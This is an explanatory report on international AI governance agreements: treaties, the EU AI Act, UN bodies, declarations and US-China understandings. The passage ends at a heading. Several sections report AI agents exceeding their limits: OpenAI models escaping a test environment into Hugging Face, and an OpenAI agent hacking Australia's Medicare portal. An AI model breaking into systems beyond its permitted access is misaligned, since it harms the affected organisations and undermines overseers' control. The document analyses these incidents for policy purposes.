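# International agreements on advanced AI as a baseline for global governance

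## What it means for an agreement to set a baseline

International agreements on advanced AI are commitments between states about how governments and companies develop and use the most capable AI systems. A baseline is a minimum that all parties to an agreement accept. Much of the interest in these agreements comes from dangers that cross borders. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the United Nations in September 2026 that he saw risks from autonomous systems that escape control, misuse by people seeking weapons of mass destruction, and wide political and economic disruption (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). Governments, researchers and AI companies disagree about whether states should set a baseline for AI, what it should contain, and whether the rest of AI governance should build on it.

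US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026 (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Trump told NBC that both leaders favored at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). To define that minimum, negotiators would have to decide what it requires and of whom, how binding each government's commitment is, and what happens when a party doesn't meet it.

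### A floor and a foundation

People use "baseline" in two senses. The first is a floor, meaning a set of minimum duties for those who build advanced AI. Every party to the agreement must meet the floor but can demand more at home. If the agreement required a safety test before release, every country would have to hold its companies to that test, and any country could also add a licensing system. A limit on AI development can also be a floor in this sense. A treaty that bans training runs above a certain size sets a minimum level of restriction, and a more cautious government could set a lower limit for its own companies.

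In the other sense, a baseline is a foundation, a first agreement on which states later build wider governance. For this purpose, strict initial duties matter less than regular meetings of the parties, a permanent staff, a source of shared scientific advice, and a procedure for adding rules.

A proposal can set a floor, or minimum standard, without providing a foundation for further governance. Two governments could sign a two-page treaty that only requires their companies to test every new model for its ability to help build biological weapons. No other country could join, and nobody would be responsible for updating the test. The US-China understanding on military AI is similarly bare, as US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Under it, no major operation should start without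 a human involved, although this concerns how armies use AI and not how companies build it.

Balakrishnan, by contrast, told the UN that states should explore all options, including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Garekar describes this as a broad treaty that sets principles and creates cooperative institutions. Such a treaty might not give AI companies any new duties when it took effect.

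In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, propose a draft agreement. It would both require every party to stop the largest training runs and set up two bodies. These are an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its initial members, and a technical body to coordinate the restrictions.

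Distinguishing the senses of "baseline" helps in judging evidence. If nearly every state joins a modest first treaty, that counts in favor of the treaty as a foundation, but it doesn't show whether the treaty's duties are strict enough to prevent a disaster.

### How states bind themselves and their companies

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the general rules for making and leaving one. When a government signs a treaty that requires ratification, it endorses the text and takes on a limited duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. Ratification is the state's consent to be bound, and it often requires a domestic vote. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators present, though presidents also conclude many binding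 agreements in other ways.

A treaty may have no legal force even after some states have ratified it. Negotiators specify in the text how many states must ratify it before it takes effect, and sometimes which ones. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force because 44 named states must ratify it, and several have not done so. If an AI treaty required ratification by the United States and China, either could prevent it from taking effect. Without that requirement, it could take effect quickly but bind few of the most important AI companies.

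A state can also join with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of particular provisions for that state. A reservation to a minimum duty therefore lowers the baseline for the state that makes it. The Vienna Convention rules out reservations that are incompatible with a treaty's object and purpose, and negotiators may forbid reservations altogether, as they did in the 1992 climate convention.

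An agreement's rules on leaving matter as much as its rules on joining. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, summarizes the Vienna Convention's rules on withdrawal. A party may withdraw as the treaty's terms allow, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no terms on withdrawal, a party generally cannot leave unless the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. An unforeseen change of circumstances justifies leaving only if the original circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. Finke thinks this test could be met if a country outside an AI treaty gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the treaty's members.

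Most negotiators would rather write an exit clause than argue over that standard. For a treaty that limits training, Finke recommends four months' notice. He imagines an outsider that has obtained enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and has started to build the facility. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time the outsider was ready. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements. If a leading member left, the others would also have only four months to prepare.

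Treaties of this kind bind states, but private companies build most of the leading models, so national law has to impose the obligations on them. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 shows the usual method. It obliges each party to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing what the convention forbids the state to do, and to pass criminal laws to that effect. An AI treaty might oblige each party to ensure that nobody trains a model above a given size without approval. The legislature would then require a license, and a regulator would inspect developers and punish those who trained without one. If the regulator failed to enforce the requirement, the state would be in breach of the treaty, whatever the company had done. The state could not use its domestic law as an excuse, because the Vienna Convention excludes that defense. A company that moved its work to a country outside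 the treaty would avoid these controls unless its home state's law also applied to its work abroad.

### Soft law and framework conventions

Governments often choose soft law, meaning declarations, commitments and standards that carry political weight but no legal duty. Officials can finish a declaration in weeks, revise it without a vote in parliament, and invite companies to sign alongside states. But a government that ignores it breaks no law. In September 2026, as Garekar reported, more than 20 countries and the European Union signed a declaration calling for binding international oversight of frontier models, though the declaration itself is not binding.

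A framework convention lies between a declaration and a complete treaty. It is a binding treaty, but it sets principles and institutions first and leaves detailed duties to later agreements, usually called protocols, which each state may accept or decline. The model is the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. Its parties agreed on the objective of stabilizing greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent dangerous interference with the climate. They also agreed to report their emissions and meet regularly, and they set up a secretariat, but they accepted no binding targets for cutting emissions.

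The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added legally binding emissions targets for industrialized countries to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, though it had ratified the convention in 1992. The Paris Agreement of 2015 instead requires every party to prepare and report its own target, but creates no legal duty to achieve it. The convention therefore served as a foundation for two quite different agreements. But the minimum it set was low, and almost thirteen years passed between its adoption and the day Kyoto's binding targets took effect.

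A complete treaty includes the most demanding duties in its original text. The Chemical Weapons Convention did this with its ban and inspections. Scher and colleagues draft their AI agreement the same way, although they also describe stages by which states could work up to it. Supporters of this approach must persuade governments to accept these duties before any shared institution exists to reassure them.

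### The five choices in every proposal

Whatever its legal form, a proposal has to specify which systems it covers, what it requires, who must join, how the parties check compliance, and what happens after a breach.

Defining which AI systems an agreement covers is difficult because the common terms for powerful AI were not made for legal use. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model may qualify one year and not the next. Transformative AI means AI that would change society and the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. Because this definition depends on effects, a regulator who waited to see them would act too late. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

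In the United States, "superintelligence" now has a second meaning. In September 2026, Trump issued an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The order takes its definition from existing US law on AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set, including spam filters. The White House has also announced that Xi agreed to the new term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). A clause on "super intelligence" in a US-China text could therefore apply to almost every AI product on sale, or only to machines that outthink people at nearly everything, depending on which definition the drafters used.

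Many proposals avoid these words by counting compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, whether or not the model has been found to be dangerous. Developers can estimate training compute before they start, but they learn what a model can do only after training it. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

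Scher and colleagues use two thresholds for training compute. Below 10^22 FLOP, a developer needs no permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24, the authorities must approve and monitor the training run, and above 10^24 the agreement prohibits it. By their figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Their agreement would prohibit a new training run of either size, while the same run would fall below the EU's threshold for presuming risk. Both sets of rules are triggered by training compute, but they set very different baselines because their thresholds and consequences differ.

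A compute threshold also becomes outdated as better algorithms and data let developers get more capability from the same compute. Finke points out that a cap on compute would therefore not pause AI progress by itself, even if it were lower than what companies commonly use. Scher and colleagues accept this, and concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities. They therefore propose a low threshold and restrictions on research into better algorithms. The parties could also raise the threshold as safety improves, though Finke notes that a high enough limit would amount to ending the agreement.

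An agreement's requirements can be light, such as notifying other governments of a large training run or reporting accidents. Heavier ones include testing by outsiders and protecting a model's parameters against theft, and the strictest is a ban on building a system at all. Garekar quotes Balakrishnan's call for testing before deployment, limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. Scher's group proposes a ban, which requires much more control over who owns chips and what they do with them.

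Which countries need to join an agreement depends on its purpose. A notification system is useful with two members, but a halt with only two would be useful briefly, if at all. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that a US-China pause without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before the next competitor caught up. They want the United States and China to lead and nearly all other countries to follow. Balakrishnan argues that an arrangement will last only if every state has a meaningful stake in it, including those without advanced models.

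Parties can check compliance through company reports, inspections, intelligence agencies or the tracking of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) links this choice to national security, arguing that effective verification could make countries more confident that rivals would not exploit their caution by cutting corners. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists substantial political will among the requirements for verification. Methods of checking can also create new duties. To make secret training harder, Scher's group would ban anyone from keeping the equivalent of more than 16 H100s, which are powerful Nvidia AI chips, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect universities and small firms that have no plans to build a frontier model.

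The Vienna Convention lets parties suspend or end a treaty after another party seriously breaches it, which is a poor remedy if the treaty exists to prevent a race. Finke describes the usual alternatives as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto. He also mentions proposals for technical controls that would let parties halt one another's AI development. Without such controls, he expects the great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations. Scher and colleagues would add visa bans and, if necessary, action to disrupt a forbidden project.

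People take four positions on these choices. Some want a binding minimum of safety duties for everyone who develops frontier AI. Others want a treaty that prohibits superintelligence, or pauses work toward it, until researchers know how to build it safely. A third group prefers a gradual approach that begins with the few states and companies at the frontier and adds others later. A fourth opposes any global baseline and would leave the matter to national law and looser cooperation. These groups disagree about whether rival states would gain from keeping an agreement, whether anyone could verify it, and how much treaties change what states do. They also disagree about whether negotiators could write rules in time and keep them correct as AI changes, and about who would run the institutions.

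## What states had agreed on advanced AI by December 2026

By early December 2026, no treaty in force imposed duties on companies that build frontier AI. The first treaty on AI in general still needed ratifications to take effect, and the European Union was enforcing its own law on the largest models offered in Europe. The other agreements were political: new bodies at the United Nations, declarations by groups of governments and companies, and an understanding between the United States and China that each government described in its own words.

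### The Council of Europe's convention

In September 2024, the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organization of 46 European states separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. The convention applies to any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It has no compute threshold or category for frontier models, so the same articles apply to a welfare office's scoring program and to the most capable chatbot.

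Each party must take measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures include monitoring, documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before first use and after significant changes. Parties must also consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, though each party decides for itself. No article deals directly with the danger that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, though such a model would threaten human rights.

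The convention leaves out much of the work on frontier AI. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each party declares whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that Norway will apply the obligations to private companies, Ukraine will take other measures, and the EU will apply the obligations through its AI Act. The convention therefore adds little to existing law for a company selling models in Europe.

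Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defense. It also does not cover research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with rights or democracy. A company could therefore spend months training a dangerous model before most of the convention's duties applied.

The parties mainly check their own compliance. Each must set up an independent body to oversee compliance at home, and must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The convention provides for no international inspectors or penalties. Parties must settle disagreements about its meaning by negotiation or other peaceful means, and can leave with a little over three months' notice.

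Twenty states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Israel, have signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, as has the EU. China has not signed. Only Council of Europe members, the EU and the outside states that helped draft the convention may sign it. Any other state, including China, needs an invitation after the convention takes effect, and a single party can block that invitation.

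The convention will take effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The EU, which is not a member, ratified on May 15, 2026. Bosnia and Herzegovina, which is a member, followed on October 28, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), and the Council of Europe's list for November shows no further ratification. Three more signatories must ratify, at least two of them members. The convention takes effect more than three months after the fifth ratification, so even if all three ratified in December, it could not take effect before April 2027.

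The convention is a better foundation for further agreements than its duties alone suggest. It provides for meetings of the parties and a secretariat, and its preamble mentions the possibility of further instruments on specific issues. States could use those provisions to add a protocol on frontier models. Amending the convention itself would be harder, because every party would have to accept the change.

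### The EU's rules for the largest models

The EU AI Act is a regulation that applies directly in the EU's 27 member states. Other countries cannot join it, but The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* explains that its rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, have to comply if they want EU customers, but a developer that keeps its model out of the EU does not have to.

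Developers of models above the EU AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold must evaluate the models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering. They must also notify the European Commission when they know they are developing such a model. Most of the companies concerned have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to meet these duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

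The duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It now does so through its AI Office. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, the office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The office can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026).

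Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24. In July, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Any agreement that relies on incident reports could face the same problem, because even a regulator with legal powers may depend on a company to tell it what happened.

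In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the hacking of other firms by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents as the first test of the AI Office's new powers. The Office was investigating both companies, but lawyers disputed whether the Act covered these cases, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. It is hard to say whether the exemption covers an agent that starts in a closed test and ends up inside another company's computers. The Act also exempts systems that serve only military, defense or national security purposes, so a government could develop such a system outside these rules.

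### The United Nations

Nearly every state takes part in the UN's work on AI, but that work has not produced duties for frontier developers. In September 2024, the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text on digital technology whose plans for AI governance cover only non-military uses. In it, states agreed to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. An August 2025 resolution gave the panel 40 members, who serve as individual experts and write an annual report meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The United States voted against the list of members in February 2026.

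The panel released a preliminary report at the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. It documents human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) describe the report as evidence of an urgent need for guardrails. They write as advocates whose organization, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had proposed an international panel on AI to the UN in 2023.

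At the same meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced a pledge on child safety, a network to build AI skills and capacity, a Global Fund for AI and an initiative on environmental transparency. These respond to concerns many governments have about AI today, but none sets rules for training or releasing frontier models. Guterres is leaving office after a decade, so his successor will have to continue them.

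The UN Security Council could do more, because it can bind all UN members unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the decision. It met to discuss AI on September 23, 2026. In November, nine governments signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). The declaration lists the council's meeting among the efforts that prepared the way for cooperation, but cites no resolution from it.

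### Declarations and company commitments

Governments and companies have made their most specific promises about frontier AI in non-binding texts. In November 2023, the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, recognizing that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm but committing to little beyond further cooperation. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made their own commitments. The companies included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic from the United States and Zhipu AI from China.

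Each company promised to publish a safety framework and define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. No other government-sponsored text comes so close to a worldwide limit on development. But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether its models have reached them. The commitments include no penalty for a company that breaks its promise, though it would face embarrassment and perhaps pressure from governments.

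On September 21, 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which addresses states as well. Its 22 signatories are leaders and foreign ministers of 20 states and the president of the European Commission. The states include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China have not signed, and France, the United Kingdom and Japan had not signed when Finland published the text. Other leaders can still add their names.

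The statement is weaker than Garekar's report of it as a declaration calling for binding international oversight. It does not contain the word "binding". It calls on companies to develop safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It calls on UN members only to "explore" creating a new institution, which could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. It does not propose any thresholds or call on governments to pass the laws that would make testing mandatory.

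The statement is still useful evidence of what these governments would consider. In it, 20 states from several continents raised the possibility of an institution able to verify compliance, which would go well beyond the Council of Europe's convention.

The Paris Declaration of November 9 is longer, and companies signed it too. The Government of the Netherlands lists the signatory governments as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies that signed are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Five of the nine governments had also signed the Finnish-Norwegian call.

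The first of its three commitments is to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, particularly cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings from their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository of testing methods and results. An existing network of government testing bodies could help make the results comparable.

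In the second commitment, on responsibility, signatories promise to ensure strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, with independent evaluation. Developers will disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of. Signatories also promise mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training and internal use, a stage of development that the Council of Europe's convention mostly leaves out. They only acknowledge the risk that users will remove the safeguards from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

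The third commitment is to share information, with rapid alerts, common categories for incidents and secure channels for whistleblowers. The text only recognizes the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which leaves open whether one will exist. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but the text does not specify who decides when that is. It names no body to check the signatories' progress and sets no consequences for those that make none.

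Missing signatories limit what the declaration can achieve. Neither the United States nor China signed, and their governments have the most direct authority over leading developers. Google, Meta and Amazon did not sign either, nor did any Chinese developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did, which gives the declaration some reach inside the United States without the government's signature. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that officials in Brussels are interested in a global AI deal after the US midterm elections of November 2026.

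### The United States and China

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Washington summit produced plans for a dialogue on AI and a channel for contact about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, and said it would meet by November. China's foreign ministry confirmed the arrangement in a one-page statement with little detail, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

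Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, but Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would call for its use or what each side would have to tell the other. The published terms do not settle whether Washington would have to warn Beijing, or how soon, if an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network.

On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange would not oblige either country to adopt those practices. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

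After Shenzhen, the two governments described the outcome differently. Trump spoke of "minimum guardrails" that neither leader had defined. Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not use that phrase. It reports Xi saying that the countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It also uses "artificial intelligence" throughout, not the White House's term "super intelligence".

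The accounts differ more on military AI. Bessent said on November 20 that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the same interview, AsiaOne reports, he said more narrowly that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. An air defense system that fires at a single drone without human involvement would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. Xinhua mentions no military agreement, though Xi's general principle of human control could include armed forces.

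In November 2024, Xi and then US president Joe Biden made a narrower promise when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would extend the idea to conventional operations, where the need for speed gives armed forces more reason to hand decisions to machines.

It is unclear whether the AI dialogue has met. Both governments had planned a session for November, but neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor AsiaOne's report on Bessent's interview mentions one. Competition continued in the meantime. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers. Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies in Miami. They also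 have tariff cuts and a trade truce to discuss there, which may leave less time for AI.

### The duties that recur

Testing is the most widely shared duty in these texts. The Council of Europe's convention requires it before first use where appropriate, the EU requires developers to evaluate the largest models, and the Finnish-Norwegian call and the Paris Declaration add independent evaluators. The United States expects to discuss testing methods with China. The agreement is limited, however, because the texts do not set a common test or a result that would stop a release in every country.

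Serious-incident reporting also appears in the EU's law, the call, the Paris Declaration and the US-China channel, but the recipients differ. A European regulator can punish a company that fails to report, while the US-China channel would carry warnings between governments. Statements from Finland, Norway, China and the United States also share the principle that humans should stay in control of AI, but they do not turn it into a requirement that an engineer could test.

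The duties that cover frontier models worldwide are not legally binding. The EU's duties are binding but apply only to developers that offer models in the EU. The Council of Europe's convention will bind its parties if it takes effect, but it leaves them wide discretion over how to address private companies. None of these agreements sets an international cap on training compute or gives an international body the right to inspect developers.

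| Instrument | Signatories or members | Legal force | Main duties | Checking | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | 20 states and the EU; two ratifications by late November 2026 | Treaty, not yet in force | Manage risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law; test where appropriate | National oversight bodies; reports to the parties | None; parties settle disputes by negotiation |
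| EU AI Act, rules for the largest models | 27 EU members; applies to foreign companies that offer models in the EU | Binding regional law; enforcement since August 2026 | Notify, evaluate, mitigate risks, secure models, report serious incidents | AI Office can demand documents and access to models | Fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher; withdrawal from the EU market |
| UN Global Digital Compact, panel and dialogue | Open to all UN members | Non-binding | Discuss governance and share scientific advice; no duties for developers | Panel reports on AI, not on compliance | None |
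| Seoul company commitments (2024) | 16 companies at launch | Voluntary | Publish safety frameworks; do not develop or deploy models above the company's own risk thresholds | Companies' own reports | None |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | Leaders and ministers of 20 states, and the European Commission president | Political statement | Test before release, share incident reports, explore an institution | None yet; the proposed institution could enable it | None |
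| Paris Declaration (November 2026) | Nine governments and nine companies | Political statement | Common evaluation framework, disclosure, shutdown mechanisms, incident alerts | Published findings; independent evaluation where appropriate | None of its own |
| US-China understandings (September and November 2026) | Two governments | Political statements | Hold a dialogue and warn of incidents; by the US account, involve humans in major military operations | None announced | None announced |

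## The case for a binding minimum of safety duties

Supporters of a binding minimum want a treaty that requires governments to impose the same basic safety duties on every company that builds frontier AI. They see this as ordinary safety regulation, like the rules for airliners and ships, for a technology that can cause accidents on a different continent from where it was built.

### Why national rules fall short

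The case for a binding minimum begins with the risk that AI developed in one country could harm people in others. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), a report by twelve academics, policy researchers and Microsoft employees, describes several ways this could happen. A company can offer a model online to users everywhere, and criminals can use it to defraud people in any country. Thieves can copy a model exactly, because it is a digital file. Terrorists who design a pathogen with a model's help can release it far from where the model runs.

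When harm falls abroad, a government has less reason to prevent it. Suppose a testing program costs $100 million and would prevent $1 billion in expected damage worldwide, 5% of it in the developer's home country. The benefit to the world is ten times the cost, but the home country saves only $50 million. A government that considered only its own citizens would not require the program unless their share of the damage exceeded 10%. The developer has even less reason to pay for testing, because the damage costs it money only through lawsuits, fines and lost customers.

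Trager and colleagues expect companies in an unrestrained race to spend as little as they can on safety, and governments to loosen their rules if they think this will help their own companies. A binding minimum would prevent companies from undercutting rivals by skipping safety tests. Companies under strict laws might lobby for the minimum so that foreign rivals face the same costs. Trager and colleagues cite a belief that this motive helped persuade American industry to support the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer.

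Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the 2026 International AI Safety Report, thinks an agreement is in every country's rational interest, as it was with nuclear risks, according to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*.

The argument is weaker for the largest countries and the worst disasters. The United States has so many computers and AI users that it would probably suffer well over 10% of the damage from a global cyberattack. A disaster that killed people everywhere would give each government good reason to act alone, if it believed the danger was real. Governments also do not always race to the bottom. The EU regulates frontier models without waiting for others, and Trager and colleagues note that the EU's privacy law has influenced companies or governments in at least 120 countries.

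### The Medicare breach

Early on June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent told to research medical spending tried to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. When that failed, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to parliament, reports that the agent hacked the portal. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards on its public models. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the Australian government confirmed the agent read public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

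OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on September 10. The prime minister's office learned about the breach nine days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", as Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. He also described the breach in a speech at the UN and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026).

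The prime minister's office heard about the breach 92 days after it happened. A duty to report would have shortened only part of that delay. If OpenAI had been required to notify Australia within three days of discovering a breach, its email would have arrived by August 15, at least 26 days earlier, and Services Australia could have closed the security hole almost a month sooner.

The deadline would not have shortened the time before OpenAI noticed the breach, which could have been as long as 54 days. To shorten that time, a treaty would have to require companies to monitor their agents while they run. The last nine days of delay occurred in Australia. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff found the message about 36 hours later. Services Australia also has a security center that works around the clock. A treaty could require each government to name an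 urgent contact for AI incidents, and each company to use it.

Much would also depend on the definition of an incident. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability". The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights. An incident in which an agent read program files but left patient records alone might not meet that definition. A rule that covered any unauthorized entry by an AI agent would have included the Medicare case but also produced many more reports.

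Australia would have struggled to impose any of these duties alone, because OpenAI is an American company and was using the agent internally. The breach is therefore good evidence for a treaty that includes the United States, but weaker evidence for one that doesn't. No reporting rule, however, would have kept the agent out of the portal.

### Six duties and how to evade them

Most proposals for a minimum draw on the same six duties. A company could comply with each of them on paper while changing little.

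**Testing before deployment** requires a developer to look for dangerous abilities and behavior before it releases a model. A developer could make the tests easier to pass by choosing undemanding ones, or by testing the model without the tools that customers will connect to it. The definition of "deployment" also matters, because a test required only before public release would have missed the Medicare agent, which OpenAI was using internally. Trager and colleagues would make companies send regulators details of the training method, data and hardware before they build a model.

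**Independent evaluation** brings in people who don't work for the developer. Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), compared its inspections to an elevator company's, and remarked that a sign saying the owner of the house had done the inspection might be less credible. The Finnish-Norwegian call of September 2026 asks for qualified outside experts with enough access to judge the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Without that requirement, a developer could give evaluators only a chat window for three days and then advertise their approval. Some tests require access to a model's internal parameters or training environment, but each outsider with that access is another person who could leak the model.

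**Protection of model weights**, the trained parameters that make up a model, is meant to stop theft. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a thief could use a model they couldn't have built. A company might pass a checklist-based cybersecurity audit and still be unable to keep out a foreign intelligence service. The duty makes little sense for open-weight models, whose weights the developer publishes, so a treaty would have to either exempt these models or restrict their release.

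Incident reporting can fail when companies report too little or too much. A company might classify a break-in as a routine software flaw, or bury it among thousands of trivial reports that no regulator has time to read.

**The ability to shut a model down** can be hard to maintain once the model runs beyond its developer's computers. In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) warn that switching off AI agents could be difficult if financial markets depended on them, or if they could copy themselves faster than their operators could stop them. A developer might have a shutdown procedure that it has never tried on a model in use, or that doesn't reach copies on customers' machines. Regular drills would expose some of these problems, but they would interrupt the service.

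Liability makes developers pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to take precautions that no regulator has thought of. Trager and colleagues consider existing American law inadequate, partly because many victims would struggle to establish a right to sue, and they want new penalties for breaking the standards. A victim abroad would also have to sue in a foreign court. A developer could also put a risky project in a subsidiary with few assets. The 1963 Vienna Convention on nuclear liability deals with this by requiring plant operators to carry insurance or other financial security, but an AI catastrophe could cost more than any insurer could pay.

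### Two designs for a framework convention

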